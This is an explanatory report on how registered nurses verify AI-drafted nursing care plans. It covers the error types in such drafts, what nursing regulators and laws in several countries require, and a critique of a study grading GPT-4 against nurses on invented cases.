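# How registered nurses verify AI-assisted care plans, and what they are accountable for

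## What a nursing care plan is and where AI enters it

A nursing care plan sets out a patient's nursing problems, the goals for each one, the actions nurses will take and how they will judge progress. Registered nurses write these plans, and colleagues on later shifts work from them. AI systems can now draft a plan in seconds, but the nurse who puts it into use is accountable for the care that follows, so they have to check whether it is right for the patient. This takes some knowledge of how nurses develop a plan without AI, because most of those steps have already been done by the time the nurse sees the draft.

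### From assessment to evaluation

Nurses develop a care plan through the nursing process, a cycle of assessing, diagnosing, planning, acting and evaluating. Sources count either five or six steps, but the difference matters little. StatPearls (2025), a medical reference work, lists five. WTCS's *2.4 The Nursing Process*, a chapter in a textbook from Wisconsin's technical colleges, follows the American Nurses Association in listing six, because it separates choosing goals from planning actions.

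Mr. Hernandez is an invented patient who appears in OpenWA's *15.7 Putting It All Together* and in the teaching material of CCBC, a community college in Maryland. He is 54 and in hospital because his heart failure has worsened. He tells the nurse his breathing has been getting worse for three days and his feet are swollen. What a patient or caregiver reports is called subjective data. The nurse then collects objective data: a blood pressure of 154/94, 24 breaths a minute, an oxygen saturation of only 88%, fine crackling at the base of both lungs, an extra heart sound, and swelling that reaches halfway to the knee and stays dented after a finger presses it. His chart shows he has gained ten pounds since an office visit the week before.

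Next the nurse groups related findings and identifies the problem they point to. Crackles, swelling and fast weight gain all point to excess fluid, so the nurse writes "Excess Fluid Volume", gives the body's failing regulation of fluid as the cause, and lists the findings as evidence. This is a nursing diagnosis, which CCBC's *5.4 Diagnosis* defines as a clinical judgement about a person's response to a health condition or life process, or vulnerability to such a response. A medical diagnosis names the disease, which here is heart failure. Careful Nursing's *Nursing Diagnosis-outcomes-interventions*, a guide to a practice model used in some Irish hospitals, gives a clearer example of the difference. A patient's stroke is the medical diagnosis, and his difficulty feeding himself afterwards is a nursing diagnosis.

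The nurse then sets goals, with the patient where possible. StatPearls recommends that goals be specific, measurable, attainable, realistic and timed, so "breathes better" is too vague. A goal for Mr. Hernandez might be that, within 24 hours, he has lost at least two pounds and his resting oxygen saturation is within the range his prescriber has set. The nurse chooses interventions, or actions, to meet the goals. Nurses weigh him every morning on the same scale, measure his fluid intake and output, keep him propped upright, listen to his lungs each shift, and give the diuretic (a drug that makes the kidneys shed fluid) that his prescriber has ordered. The nurse responds to his oxygen saturation of 88% immediately, without waiting for the plan to be written.

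The last step is evaluation. The next morning, the nurse repeats the measurements, compares them with the first set, and keeps or changes the plan. If the patient has lost no weight, the nurse calls the prescriber and rechecks the diagnosis.

Herdman, Kamitsuru and Lopes (2024), in *Nursing Diagnoses*, write that the steps of this process overlap in the nurse's mind, and that nurses revisit earlier conclusions when new information arrives. They also separate diagnosing, which is thinking, from documenting, which passes the result to colleagues. They write that it is not enough to finish an assessment, turn to the record and pick a diagnosis with no logical connection to the findings. An AI draft makes that shortcut easier because it shows a diagnosis before the nurse has chosen one.

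### Three standard vocabularies

Plans in free text are hard to search or compare, so many nurses write them in standard terms. NANDA-I supplies the diagnoses. The edition edited by Herdman and colleagues has 277, including 56 new ones. NOC, the Nursing Outcomes Classification, supplies the outcomes to measure. The seventh edition of *Nursing Outcomes Classification (NOC)* contains 612. According to the National Library of Medicine, each has a definition, a list of indicators and a five-point scale for the patient's status. NIC, the Nursing Interventions Classification, supplies the actions. According to the University of Iowa College of Nursing's *NIC Overview*, there are 614, each with a name, a definition, a set of activities and background reading.

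Nurses link diagnoses, outcomes and interventions in a care plan. In *Identifying Frequently Used NANDA-I Nursing Diagnoses, NOC Outcomes, NIC Interventions*, Shin, Choi and Lee (2021) studied the records of 57 residents of Korean nursing homes. One of the most common chains ran from the diagnosis "risk for falls" to the outcome "fall prevention behavior" to the intervention "fall prevention". This chain would also suit Mr. Hernandez once a diuretic makes him hurry to the toilet at night. A nurse might score his fall prevention behavior at 2 on admission, aim for 4, and choose the activities under "fall prevention" that fit him and his room.

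These vocabularies change between editions. The current NANDA-I edition has "Excessive fluid volume" where the textbook plan for Mr. Hernandez has "Excess", and "Risk for adult falls" where the Korean nurses had "risk for falls". A language model was trained on years of text in the older terms, so an AI draft may well mix editions, which is more untidy than dangerous. NANDA International became the International Nursing Knowledge Association (INKA) in May 2026, according to INKA's *Our Story*. INKA's *NANDA-I Nursing Diagnoses* announces a 2027 edition that will include the association's own goals, outcomes and nursing actions alongside the diagnoses.

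### How a language model drafts a plan

A large language model is an AI system trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes an answer piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the request and what it has written so far. Some products then compare the answer with the patient's record, but this step does not check it against the patient's actual condition.

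The simplest input is a typed summary of the patient. Researchers at Columbia University developed a format for summaries of older adults in hospital with lung cancer. They gave ChatGPT detailed information about a patient and a list of questions to consider, and refined this format over ten rounds on 22 hypothetical cases until the plans were consistent and resembled ordinary nursing care plans. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Revolutionize the Care Nurses Deliver*, Columbia University School of Nursing's own announcement of the study, the drafts gave priority to oxygenation, infection prevention, fall risk and emotional support, and explained each suggested action. On a ward, unlike in a hypothetical case, the summary can leave out relevant facts, because it contains only what a busy nurse thought worth typing.

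In other cases, AI is asked for much less than a plan. Gilart, Bocchino and colleagues (2025), in *The Integration of AI into the Nursing Process*, told the model GPT-4 to "act as a nursing professional", read a case, and choose one diagnosis, one outcome and one intervention from multiple-choice lists. Even a good result on such a selection task is little guide to what the same model would leave out of a plan it wrote from scratch.

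AI tools inside the electronic health record can work from data extracted from it, such as vital signs, medication lists and earlier notes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Nurses’ Attitudes and Experiences With Generative AI in Clinical Practice* that nurses have begun to draft handover notes and nursing diagnoses within the record with these tools, and they cite two studies in which this cut the time by around 40%. But gaps or errors in the charting carry over into the extracted data. Of the 54 working nurses in the study by Gilart and colleagues, 46.3% said they did not document nursing diagnoses, NOC outcomes or NIC interventions at all.

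Recorded speech is another source. Software turns a bedside conversation or a spoken handover into text, and the model sorts the text into the fields of a plan. This can catch things nobody would have typed, but the software can also transcribe "fifteen" as "fifty".

From any of these inputs, a model usually produces a complete and well-organized document, even when it had little information to work with. Herdman and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve AI but shows how information can be missed. James, a new nurse in neonatal intensive care, is feeding a baby born at 27 weeks. The baby yawns, splays his fingers and hiccups, and his oxygen saturation drops three times. James may not recognize these as signs of stress, and he may be reassured by a small weight gain that is below the norm. A language model given all of this might well do better than James, because textbooks describe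 the signs. But if James thought the yawning was unimportant, he probably didn't chart it, and a model can't find it in the record. Clammy skin, or the way a patient grips the bed rail when he stands up, can go unrecorded for the same reason. Cameras and sensors can add a little of this to the record, but the rest depends on someone noticing it.

### What can be wrong with a draft

A reviewer has seven kinds of error to look for. The examples imagine a draft plan for Mr. Hernandez.

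| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented fact | The draft lists a penicillin allergy that neither he nor his record mentions. |
| Outdated data | It takes last week's office weight as his current weight, and the ten-pound gain disappears. |
| Wrong priority | It puts teaching about a low-salt diet ahead of an oxygen saturation of 88%. |
| Unsafe intervention | It tells staff to encourage three liters of fluid a day. |
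| Omission | It has nothing on falls, although he is starting a diuretic and will be up at night. |
| Generic content | "Monitor vital signs and offer emotional support", with no frequency, no threshold and nothing about him. |
| Action outside the nurse's authority | It has the nurse double the diuretic dose if his weight does not fall. |

The invented allergy is fairly easy to catch if the nurse can check the record and ask the patient. Old data are harder to catch because the record may contain the same old figure. OpenWA's *15.6 Applying the Nursing Process* advises nurses to verify what they take from the chart with the patient or a family member. Omissions are probably the hardest to catch, because the nurse has to think of the missing problem, such as falls, without being prompted by the draft.

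The limits of a nurse's authority depend on the country, the nurse's qualifications and the employer. INKA distinguishes autonomous interventions, based on nursing standards, from interdependent ones, shaped by medical and organizational standards. Propping Mr. Hernandez upright is autonomous, while giving him the diuretic is interdependent. A nurse without prescribing rights may not change the dose, even if the draft's reasoning is sensible. These limits also apply to delegation. Careful Nursing explains that NIC's editors estimate the minimum education each intervention needs, from nursing assistant to nurse with specialist training. A draft can easily assign a task to someone without the required education.

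### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility for a task is the duty to carry it out properly. It can pass from one person to another. A registered nurse may delegate some interventions to a practical nurse or nursing assistant, as WTCS notes, and supervise the work. The nursing assistant who weighs Mr. Hernandez is responsible for using the scale correctly and reporting his weight.

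Professional accountability is the duty to answer for a decision to a regulator, an employer, a court or the patient. The registered nurse remains accountable for the decision to delegate the weighing and for how the result is used in the plan. Legal liability is narrower. A person or organization that is liable can be required by law to pay compensation or face another legal consequence. In negligence cases, liability arises because a breach of duty caused harm.

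A nurse may be accountable in one of these ways but not another. A nurse who signs a draft unread, and whose patient comes to no harm, probably has little to fear from a negligence claim, but a regulator could still demand an explanation. An employer may be liable for harm from a tool it chose even if the nurse acted reasonably. Much of this depends on national law and regulators' rules. In every country, though, an AI system holds no nursing license and cannot answer to anyone, although its maker may be liable. Having software draft the plan therefore resembles delegating the task, except that no second person can be held to account for doing it badly. Ambiguity about accountability is among the concerns that Wang and colleagues identified from 13 studies of nurses' experience with these tools.

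Accountability presumes that the nurse judged the plan, and automation bias interferes with that judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or to miss what it leaves out, despite other available evidence. For example, a nurse who heard crackles in Mr. Hernandez's lungs an hour earlier might leave in the draft's statement that they are clear, or might overlook the risk of falls in a visibly unsteady man because the draft doesn't mention it. Since a draft may be right, agreeing with it is a sign of bias only when the nurse had contrary evidence and did not use it.

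### What "correct" can mean

There is rarely a single right care plan to judge errors against. Another competent nurse might put Mr. Hernandez's poor oxygenation first and write "Impaired gas exchange", which is also a NANDA-I diagnosis. Nurses do need to tell similar diagnoses apart by their signs, but both diagnoses can be true of a man with crackles in his lungs and an oxygen saturation of 88%. Under either plan, he would sit upright, be weighed daily and receive his diuretic.

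The vocabularies also leave nurses many choices. *Actions of the fall prevention protocol*, a Brazilian study, lists 42 NIC interventions for one diagnosis, risk of falls. Two nurses who choose the same intervention may still carry it out differently, because NIC fixes only its name and definition, and nurses select the activities that suit the setting. Shin and colleagues counted 2,958 different combinations of diagnosis, outcome and intervention among their 57 residents. Two nurses filled in the choices independently, then discussed any differences until they agreed.

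Researchers who grade AI care plans commonly use a panel to decide the correct answers. Gilart and colleagues asked 30 experienced nurses, in two anonymous rounds, and accepted an answer once at least 60% agreed on it, though the panel was not unanimous. The researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to settle a plan from a written case without the patient's history or direct experience of the patient. They also distinguish accurate use of the standard terms from fit with the patient's circumstances, and a plan can have the first without the second. A "correct" answer in such a study is therefore one that most of a panel would give for a written case, and a nurse who disagrees with it may be mistaken or may hold a reasonable minority view.

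In patient care, a more useful standard is whether the plan is sound. A sound plan makes statements about the patient that are true today, and its diagnoses follow from the findings. It puts the urgent problems first and omits none of them. Its actions are safe for him and within the authority of the people who will carry them out, and he agrees with its goals if he is able to. Many plans for Mr. Hernandez could meet that standard, but one that has him drinking three liters a day would fail it, whatever vocabulary it used. A plan that is sound at eight in the morning can become unsound by noon if the diuretic works too well and his blood pressure drops.

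## What regulators and laws require of the nurse and the employer

Nursing regulators broadly agree that a nurse who uses an AI-drafted care plan is accountable for it. Their guidance varies in how detailed and how binding it is. A practice standard binds every nurse on the regulator's register, who can be suspended for breaking it. Practice advice explains how a regulator thinks nurses should meet its standards. A position statement from a professional association isn't binding, though a court might treat it as evidence of good practice. Separate laws cover hospitals and other care providers, which choose the software and decide how many patients each nurse looks after.

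### Ontario's binding standard

Ontario's nursing regulator, the College of Nurses of Ontario, mentions AI in a binding practice standard, *Documentation* (2025), which took effect on February 1, 2026. The College may treat a failure to meet its standards as professional misconduct. A disciplinary panel that finds misconduct can reprimand a nurse, restrict their practice, or suspend or revoke their registration.

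Under the standard, nurses review their documentation for accuracy, including anything they generated with AI. Documentation can include the plan of care, so the rule covers AI-assisted care plans as well as notes of what a nurse has done. The College of Nurses of Ontario's *Spotlight on Documentation* (2026), dated the day the standard took effect, states the duty more fully: the accountable nurse "must review, verify and correct" AI-generated information before it becomes part of the permanent record. Under the College's guidance in *Can Nurses Use Artificial Intelligence Tools to Document Client Care?*, the nurse checks that the text is accurate, complete and appropriate, and that it reflects their own assessment, judgment and interventions.

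Only the standard is binding, and its clause on AI mentions accuracy alone. This probably makes little difference in practice, because nurses must also keep all their documentation clear and complete. A draft for Mr. Hernandez could contain no false statements and still be incomplete because it left out his risk of falling. The part about the nurse's own assessment is more demanding, because the nurse has to assess the patient as well as compare the draft with the chart.

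Some clauses that don't mention AI also apply. Nurses sign every entry, and they may not sign a document that they "know or ought to know" contains a false or misleading statement. A nurse who signs an AI draft without reading it won't know that it lists a penicillin allergy the AI invented, but arguably ought to know, because asking the patient would have exposed the error.

Nurses also may not document care before they provide it. A drafting tool that mixes plans with progress notes could lead a nurse to break this rule, for instance by recording that Mr. Hernandez has been taught about a low-salt diet when the nurse plans to teach him that afternoon. Nurses may not delete an entry once it is in the record. They can correct it, but the original has to stay legible and retrievable, so it is much cleaner to fix a draft before filing it.

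The regulator gives an example close to Mr. Hernandez's situation. In acute care, an AI scribe (software that listens to a conversation and writes the note) may not adequately record why a patient is on telemetry (remote monitoring of the heart's rhythm). It may also miss changes in the rhythm or the nurse's interpretation of them. The nurse has to check that the note includes these details.

It is less clear whether a nurse needs consent to use a tool that drafts a plan from data already in the chart. The standard's wording covers any use of AI "for the purpose of documentation", in line with the employer's policies, which seems broad enough to include such a tool. But the College's guidance concentrates on tools that record or transcribe an encounter with the patient, so a nurse in Ontario would need to check the employer's policy to be sure.

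### Alberta's advice

The College of Registered Nurses of Alberta goes into more detail in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but the document is practice advice and has less force. Its ten principles include accuracy, fairness, consent and data quality, and the regulator expects to revise it as the technology changes. Most of the advice describes what nurses "should" do, but there are a few firm prohibitions. Nurses must never put information that identifies a patient into a public tool such as ChatGPT, and the regulator warns that a privacy breach might lead to a finding of misconduct. Removing the name from a detailed case summary may not be enough, because the remaining details can still identify the patient.

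The nurse checks an output by comparing it with clinical guidelines, their own assessment and the patient's circumstances, and by looking for signs of bias. The regulator writes that factual errors in AI output "remain hard to detect" and that nobody knows how common they are. It recommends that nurses who can't verify an output themselves seek guarantees from the employer or the vendor.

Such a guarantee helps in choosing a tool but is much less useful at the bedside. If a vendor could show that 95 of every 100 drafts were free of serious error, the nurse looking at Mr. Hernandez's draft still wouldn't know whether it was one of the other five. The advice makes better sense for a tool that searches the medical literature, which is the regulator's example, than for a plan about one man whom the nurse can examine.

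Alberta's consent requirements are also stricter than Ontario's. Nurses must obtain consent before each use of an AI tool, explain the tool's purpose, benefits, limits and risks, and chart what they explained rather than only writing "patient consented". Patients can withdraw consent at any time. If a ward used an AI tool to draft every care plan and revise it each shift, nurses would, on a literal reading, have to repeat this conversation several times a day. The regulator may not have had that kind of use in mind.

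### Professional associations in the United States and Australia

In the United States, state boards license nurses, while the American Nurses Association (ANA) is a professional body with no power to discipline them. The ANA's position on AI, *ANA Position Statement* (Stokes, 2022), relies on the 2015 edition of its code of ethics. Under this position, technology supplements the nurse's knowledge and skill, so nurses are accountable for their practice "even in instances of system or technology failure".

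This accountability is narrower than it may sound. If the record system goes down overnight, the nurse is still accountable for how they care for patients without it, but not for the outage itself. Responsibility is harder to separate when AI drafts the care plan, because a fault in the draft and the nurse's failure to notice it both contribute to the same wrong plan.

The association also makes nurses who bring AI into their practice responsible for ensuring that it is valid. Yet in the same statement Stokes observes that many health record systems run on software that the law protects as a trade secret, and that the average person may be unable to tell whether such a system protects privacy as promised. A nurse on a ward is poorly placed to establish whether such software is valid. Perhaps for this reason, the association wants regulation that holds developers "morally accountable", which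 would fall well short of making them legally liable.

More recently, the association gathered nursing leaders from practice, education, research, regulation, industry and policy for a think tank on April 22, 2026. In its announcement of the results, the American Nurses Association (2026) listed the main risks, including the erosion of professional judgment through overreliance on AI, biased algorithms, the mental burden of badly introduced tools, and unclear accountability and liability when AI influences care. *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026) reported on May 6 that automation bias was also among them. The association was sure that nurses were accountable, but its experts also identified a lack of nursing-specific standards for evaluating and using AI responsibly, including at the bedside. Its planned response includes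 nurse-led guardrails and a "playbook" for nursing AI.

In August 2024, Australia's nursing regulator, the Nursing and Midwifery Board of Australia, published *Applying your code of conduct to evolving technologies* (2024), which explains how nurses' existing code applies to AI. The Australian College of Nursing, a professional body, had published a position statement a month earlier. One of the statement's principles is that nurses must always remain the decision-maker, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Recommendations for safely navigating AI in nursing* (2024).

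### The United Kingdom's new Code

UK nurses work under the Nursing and Midwifery Council's *The Code*, which is due to be replaced. It dates from 2015, before language models could draft a care plan, but its general duties still apply to AI-assisted work because everyone on the register must "exercise professional judgement" and is accountable for their work.

The Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) is revising its Code, partly because of AI. By November 2025, more than 12,500 people had answered its survey about the Code. According to the NMC's *Initial feedback on the Code calls for greater focus on AI* (2025), respondents wanted clearer standards on the safe and appropriate use of AI tools. Others wanted the Code to better guide their decisions when services are short staffed. These requests are more closely related than the NMC's summary suggests, since nurses with too many patients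 are the most likely to accept an AI-drafted care plan without checking it.

In a March paper for its governing body, the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC, 2026) described the effective use of technology and AI as a growing area of both risk and opportunity, and planned for the new Code to go live in October 2027. *Survey of nursing and midwifery workforce seeks views on AI and workplaces* (NMC, 2026) gives the date as autumn 2027. In July the governing body agreed to consult on a draft. *NMC to launch landmark consultation on new Code and Revalidation process* (NMC, 2026) lists professional accountability and the safe use of AI among the topics. The NMC also wants to write separate guidance on using technology (*NMC seeks approval for landmark consultation on the Code and revalidation*).

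The Nursing and Midwifery Council had planned to open the consultation in September 2026, but in *Future Standards* it undertook to start by the end of November instead. If the consultation lasts the planned 12 weeks, it will run until about late February 2027, leaving less time before the results report the council had scheduled for May. Until the new Code is published, UK nurses have a clear duty to account for AI-assisted care plans but little guidance from the regulator on how to check them.

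### What organizations must do

In England, a separate regulator for organizations, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), registers, assesses and rates hospitals, care homes and other providers, and can take enforcement action against them. CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (2026), last updated on May 21, connects AI to regulations that CQC already enforces. Regulation 12, on safe care, covers the safety of equipment, and CQC counts AI as equipment. Regulation 17, on governance, requires providers to manage risks and monitor outputs. Under Regulation 11, staff who ask for consent need to understand the care they are asking about. Regulations 9 and 10 cover the information people need to make choices, their privacy and their fair treatment.

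CQC draws eleven principles from this work and states that providers must follow them to use AI in line with the regulations. Several apply directly to care plans and require providers to monitor AI outputs continuously, train the staff who use the tools, and have a system for reporting and investigating errors so that they can fix the cause. If nurses on Mr. Hernandez's ward keep finding last week's weight in the drafts, it is the nurses' job to correct each draft and the provider's to find out why the error keeps happening.

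CQC doesn't assess or approve particular technologies, so a nurse can't take a hospital's good rating as an endorsement of its drafting tool. CQC is still working out how AI should affect its assessments. It acknowledges that accountability and liability can be unclear when things go wrong, that staff may lack the training or confidence to check AI outputs, and that human oversight can add to their workload.

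In the United States, hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older people, must meet federal conditions, including one on nursing, 42 CFR 482.23. *Condition of participation* (2021), the July 2021 text of that rule in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, requires hospitals to offer nursing services around the clock, with a registered nurse furnishing or supervising them. Hospitals must also ensure that nursing staff develop a care plan for each patient and keep it current. Inspectors check compliance by reviewing a sample of plans.

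That text doesn't mention AI, but it seems to follow that software can't replace the registered nurse who supervises care, however good its drafts are, and that the hospital must be able to show that its nursing staff developed the plan. This is easy enough if a nurse examined the patient, corrected the draft and adopted it, but would be harder if a nurse accepted the draft unread. A hospital that runs a drafting tool only once, on admission, could also fail to meet the duty to keep plans current.

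Canada's nursing regulators have limited authority over employers. The College of Nurses of Ontario added a section on employers to its documentation standard to stress the importance of their policies, according to its *Council approves revised Documentation practice standard*. Employers "share responsibility for client safety" and should give nurses training and an environment that supports safe care. But the college doesn't regulate employers, so it can only encourage them to do this. Alberta's regulator advises nurses who own clinics or employ others to audit the data that goes into AI systems and test the output for errors and bias. It has no authority over hospitals run by people who aren't nurses, though other laws, including those on health privacy and medical devices, still apply.

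### Accountability without control

All sides in this dispute agree that the software should not make the final decision, but they disagree about how much blame a nurse should bear for making it.

One side holds that whoever has final authority over a care plan should be fully accountable for it. The American Nurses Association's *Artificial intelligence is changing nursing. Nurses must shape what comes next* (2026) states that nurses "must remain the accountable decision-makers for patient care". On this view, the nurse has met the patient, holds a license and can reject the draft, and a person who is free to reject advice should answer for accepting it. The position is also partly self-protective, because employers or vendors who were accountable for a plan would have good reason to insist that nurses follow it.

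Critics of full accountability point out that the nurse didn't design the tool, usually didn't choose it, can't inspect it and doesn't decide how much time there is to check its output. They argue that holding the nurse fully accountable lets an employer buy a poor tool, cut the time for care planning, and then blame the nurse who signed the plan when a patient is harmed.

The regulators' texts strongly support the first side on one point, that the nurse decides what goes into the plan and is accountable for that decision. They are less clear on whether that accountability is "full". The College of Registered Nurses of Alberta writes that nurses "remain fully responsible" for decisions affecting care, but a few paragraphs later it writes that the nurse "holds primary responsibility", which implies that somebody else has a share. It also writes that organizations using AI chatbots are legally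 responsible for the information these tools provide. In Ontario, employers share responsibility, and in England, providers have duties that the CQC can enforce. A nurse can therefore be wholly accountable for accepting a bad draft while others are also accountable for the harm.

Nurses control the content of a care plan but have much less say over the AI system that drafts it. In Ontario, they must use tools that their employer has approved and follow the employer's policies on AI. Alberta encourages nurses to voice concerns about a tool, but that doesn't necessarily mean the law or a union contract protects a nurse who overrides one.

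The critics' argument is strongest on enforcement, because in Ontario the regulator that can suspend a nurse for signing a false record has no power over the hospital that gave the nurse four minutes to read it. Their argument is weaker when only the nurse could have noticed the mistake.

| Fault in Mr. Hernandez's plan | Who could have caught or prevented it | What the texts offer |
|---|---|---|
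| An invented penicillin allergy | The nurse, by asking him and checking the record | Ontario's ban on signing what a nurse ought to know is false |
| The tool keeps using old office weights | The nurse can correct one plan; the employer or vendor can fix the tool | CQC's principles on monitoring outputs and investigating errors |
| Drafts are worse for patients from some ethnic groups | Mainly the employer or vendor, who can compare many patients | Alberta asks nurses to look for such patterns; CQC expects providers to mitigate known biases |
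| The nurse had no time to check | The employer, through staffing and workload | Ontario's general duty on employers, which its nursing regulator can't enforce |

Blame for the old weight is hard to assign. A nurse who weighed Mr. Hernandez that morning and left last week's figure in the plan has little excuse. A nurse who took over at night and found last week's figure in both the draft and the chart has a better excuse. If the hospital knew of the fault and warned nobody, it should probably take most of the blame. The texts don't rule out dividing blame this way, but they give no method for doing it.

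Asking individual nurses to detect bias is the least reasonable of the four demands. A draft that underrates one patient's pain looks like an ordinary mistake. A nurse would have to compare dozens of drafts across groups of patients to see that the tool underrates pain more often in some groups than in others.

Lawyers and policymakers haven't settled who is liable either. The American Academy of Nursing (AAN) lists liability among the issues that the profession and others still need to address. In Britain, HSJ (2026), a trade journal for the health service, reported in July that organizations would be responsible if, for example, AI shared data inappropriately through electronic patient records, but that considerable uncertainty remained. Alastair Denniston's government-commissioned review of AI regulation was due to report that summer.

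### How thorough, how long, and what to keep

Regulators say that nurses should "review", "verify", "validate" or "critically appraise" a draft, but these verbs don't specify how much checking is enough. One nurse might read Mr. Hernandez's plan through, find it sensible, and sign. Another might trace the weight to its source, ask him about allergies, listen to his lungs again and consider what the draft has left out. Both could truthfully write that they had reviewed it. Ontario's guidance rules out the first approach if the nurse hasn't assessed him at all, but it doesn't specify whether every line must be checked against its source, or whether a line about medication needs closer checking than one about emotional support.

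Regulators have a fair reason for not defining an adequate check. Ontario's standard applies to every nurse in the province, including those in intensive care, schools and people's homes, and no single checklist would suit them all. Researchers have proposed frameworks for the bedside, but these are not rules. Without a set definition, a nurse may learn what counted as an adequate check only after something has gone wrong.

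Regulators pay even less attention to the time nurses need for checking AI-assisted care plans. Nurses in Ontario must document care when they provide it or as soon as possible afterward, which if anything pushes them to be quick. CQC acknowledges that oversight can add to workload, but none of its eleven principles requires providers to give staff time for it. Regulation 18, which requires providers to have enough suitable staff, would be a natural basis for such a duty, but CQC doesn't include it among its examples. This matters because employers often buy these tools to save time. An employer who plans staffing around the 40% time saving that Wang and colleagues cited needs to know whether that figure accounts for the time nurses spend checking the plans.

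Alberta's regulator gives the most helpful guidance on how nurses can show that they checked an AI suggestion. In its model chart entry, an AI tool suggests that a patient may have a urinary tract infection. The nurse records the suggestion and notes that they compared it with their current assessment, the patient's history and clinical guidelines, and found it consistent. They decide to consult a nurse practitioner about antibiotics, and describe the AI's role as supportive. The regulator also wants such entries to record the tool and the patient's informed consent. A later reader can learn far more from an entry like this than from a signature, which shows who filed a plan and when but not what they checked. Writing this much would be less practical for a care plan with thirty separate statements, and the regulator offers no shorter version.

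For transcription tools, Alberta's regulator advises deleting the original data source once a nurse has validated the text for the chart. It warns that AI-generated content may contradict the final record and may turn up in legal cases. Deletion keeps two conflicting versions from circulating, but it can also destroy important evidence. If the draft care plan had Mr. Hernandez drinking three liters a day and the final plan did not, the draft would be the best proof that the nurse had done the job properly. It would also help the employer find out how often the tool makes dangerous suggestions, which the regulator wants employers to test for.

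Ontario's standard requires nurses to capture all relevant documentation in the permanent record and to take part in the confidential destruction of temporary documents. A draft that a nurse has corrected but not yet filed could plausibly fall under either requirement. Employers should settle this in their retention policy before the tool comes into use, because a nurse who deletes drafts on their own initiative could later appear to have been hiding something.

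Disciplinary and court decisions could eventually give words like "verify" a more definite meaning. Ontario's nursing regulator holds its hearings in public, lists allegations and outcomes on its register, and makes full decisions and reasons available. It keeps investigations confidential, though, and publishes nothing about complaints it doesn't refer to a hearing. If a complaint about an AI-assisted record never reaches a hearing, other nurses in Ontario therefore can't learn from it, even if the regulator decided that the nurse's check was good enough.

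## AI care plans graded against expert answers on invented cases

How much a nurse has to correct depends on the quality of the AI's drafts, which researchers have often measured with invented patients. They write a short case, ask experienced nurses what the plan should contain, give the same case to an AI system and score its answer against the nurses'. This method is cheap, puts no patient at risk and exposes no patient records. It also lets researchers give several systems the same information, which would be hard on a ward.

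### GPT-4 against 54 nurses

Gilart and colleagues at the University of Cádiz in Spain compared GPT-4 with working nurses in a study published in May 2025. They used three hospital cases from earlier publications. One patient had a hip replacement and several chronic illnesses, another had a transient ischemic attack (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that resolves by itself), and the third had an acute coronary syndrome (a sudden drop in blood flow to the heart).

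The answers that at least 60% of the 30 experts agreed on became the reference. The researchers mixed these with wrong options of their own and with alternatives from existing databases to make a multiple-choice questionnaire. The 54 nurses and GPT-4 all answered it, and GPT-4 also received brief definitions of NANDA-I, NOC and NIC.

Two evaluators then scored the answers with an adapted version of EADE-2, a scale for the accuracy of nursing diagnoses. They rated each diagnosis, outcome and intervention from 1 to 4 for adequacy, coherence and completeness. A third evaluator settled any disagreements.

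| Case | Diagnosis | Outcome | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip replacement | Nurses 2, GPT-4 4 | Nurses 1, GPT-4 2 | Nurses 1, GPT-4 2 |
| Transient ischemic attack | Nurses 3, GPT-4 3 | Nurses 2, GPT-4 1 | Nurses 2, GPT-4 2 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | Nurses 1, GPT-4 3 | Nurses 1, GPT-4 2 | Nurses 2, GPT-4 2 |

GPT-4 scored above the nurses' median in five of the nine comparisons, matched it in three and scored below it in one. It answered all three cases in 35 seconds, while the nurses took an average of 30 minutes per diagnosis.

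Gilart and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 outscored the nurses on diagnoses, outcomes and interventions. That is roughly right, but GPT-4 didn't do very well either, with 21 of a possible 36 points. It got full marks only once, for the hip patient's diagnosis, and none of its outcomes or interventions scored more than 2 out of 4. A draft with the right diagnosis but a mediocre intervention would still need substantial work.

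### What the scores measured

GPT-4 was choosing from lists that already contained the experts' answers, so its scores reveal little about the plan it would have written itself.

The researchers credit GPT-4 with a more complete response structure and "the absence of omissions", which is odd because everyone had to choose a single option per category. The remark about omissions may be left over from an earlier version of the paper. The journal's published peer review shows that the original manuscript described GPT-4's answers as open-ended, and that a reviewer objected because the nurses had answered multiple-choice questions. Gilart, Bocchino and Gilart-Cantizano replied that they had decided to use the same format for GPT-4 and the nurses, but they don't make clear whether they ran the test again or only corrected the description.

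The scoring also favored standard wording. Gilart and colleagues attribute GPT-4's advantage largely to its alignment with the standard vocabularies and its consistent terms and structure. Almost half of the nurses said they didn't document in those vocabularies. Only eight of the 54 nurses worked on an inpatient ward, and 12 were specialists in obstetrics and gynecology, so many were answering questions about kinds of patients they rarely see. But they were experienced, averaging about 19 years, against 16 for the experts who set the reference. Some of their low scores probably reflect unfamiliar terms or reasonable disagreement with the panel, rather than poor judgment about the patient.

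Gilart and colleagues entered each case into GPT-4 only once, so their statistics are weaker than they look. They report a significant difference in all nine comparisons, with p-values below 0.001, even in the three where GPT-4 matched the nurses' median. But each comparison sets 54 nurses' scores against a single score for GPT-4. The p-values show that the nurses' scores weren't centered on that number. They don't show whether GPT-4 would give the same answer if asked again, and language models often vary in their answers.

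The timing needs similar caution. The researchers don't explain how they timed the nurses, and their abstract could mean that 30 minutes covered all three cases. More importantly, the 35 seconds cover only GPT-4's choice of answers. On a ward, a nurse would first have to assess the patient and supply the information, then check the result, and the researchers timed none of this work.

### The experts' answers

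The experts whose answers served as the reference agreed on three diagnoses for each case, nine in all. Eight of these were anxiety, impaired physical mobility or deficient knowledge. The ninth, the hip patient's risk of damaged skin, just reached the 60% threshold.

For the patient with acute coronary syndrome, the experts agreed on diagnoses of anxiety, deficient knowledge and impaired physical mobility. No diagnosis about chest pain or cardiac output reached the threshold. The researchers chose this case partly for its emotional and educational side, and the experts may have considered the cardiac problem a medical matter. But a nurse on a cardiac ward would expect a plan to cover it. Against this reference, a draft that put the cardiac problem first would have looked less accurate than one that put anxiety first.

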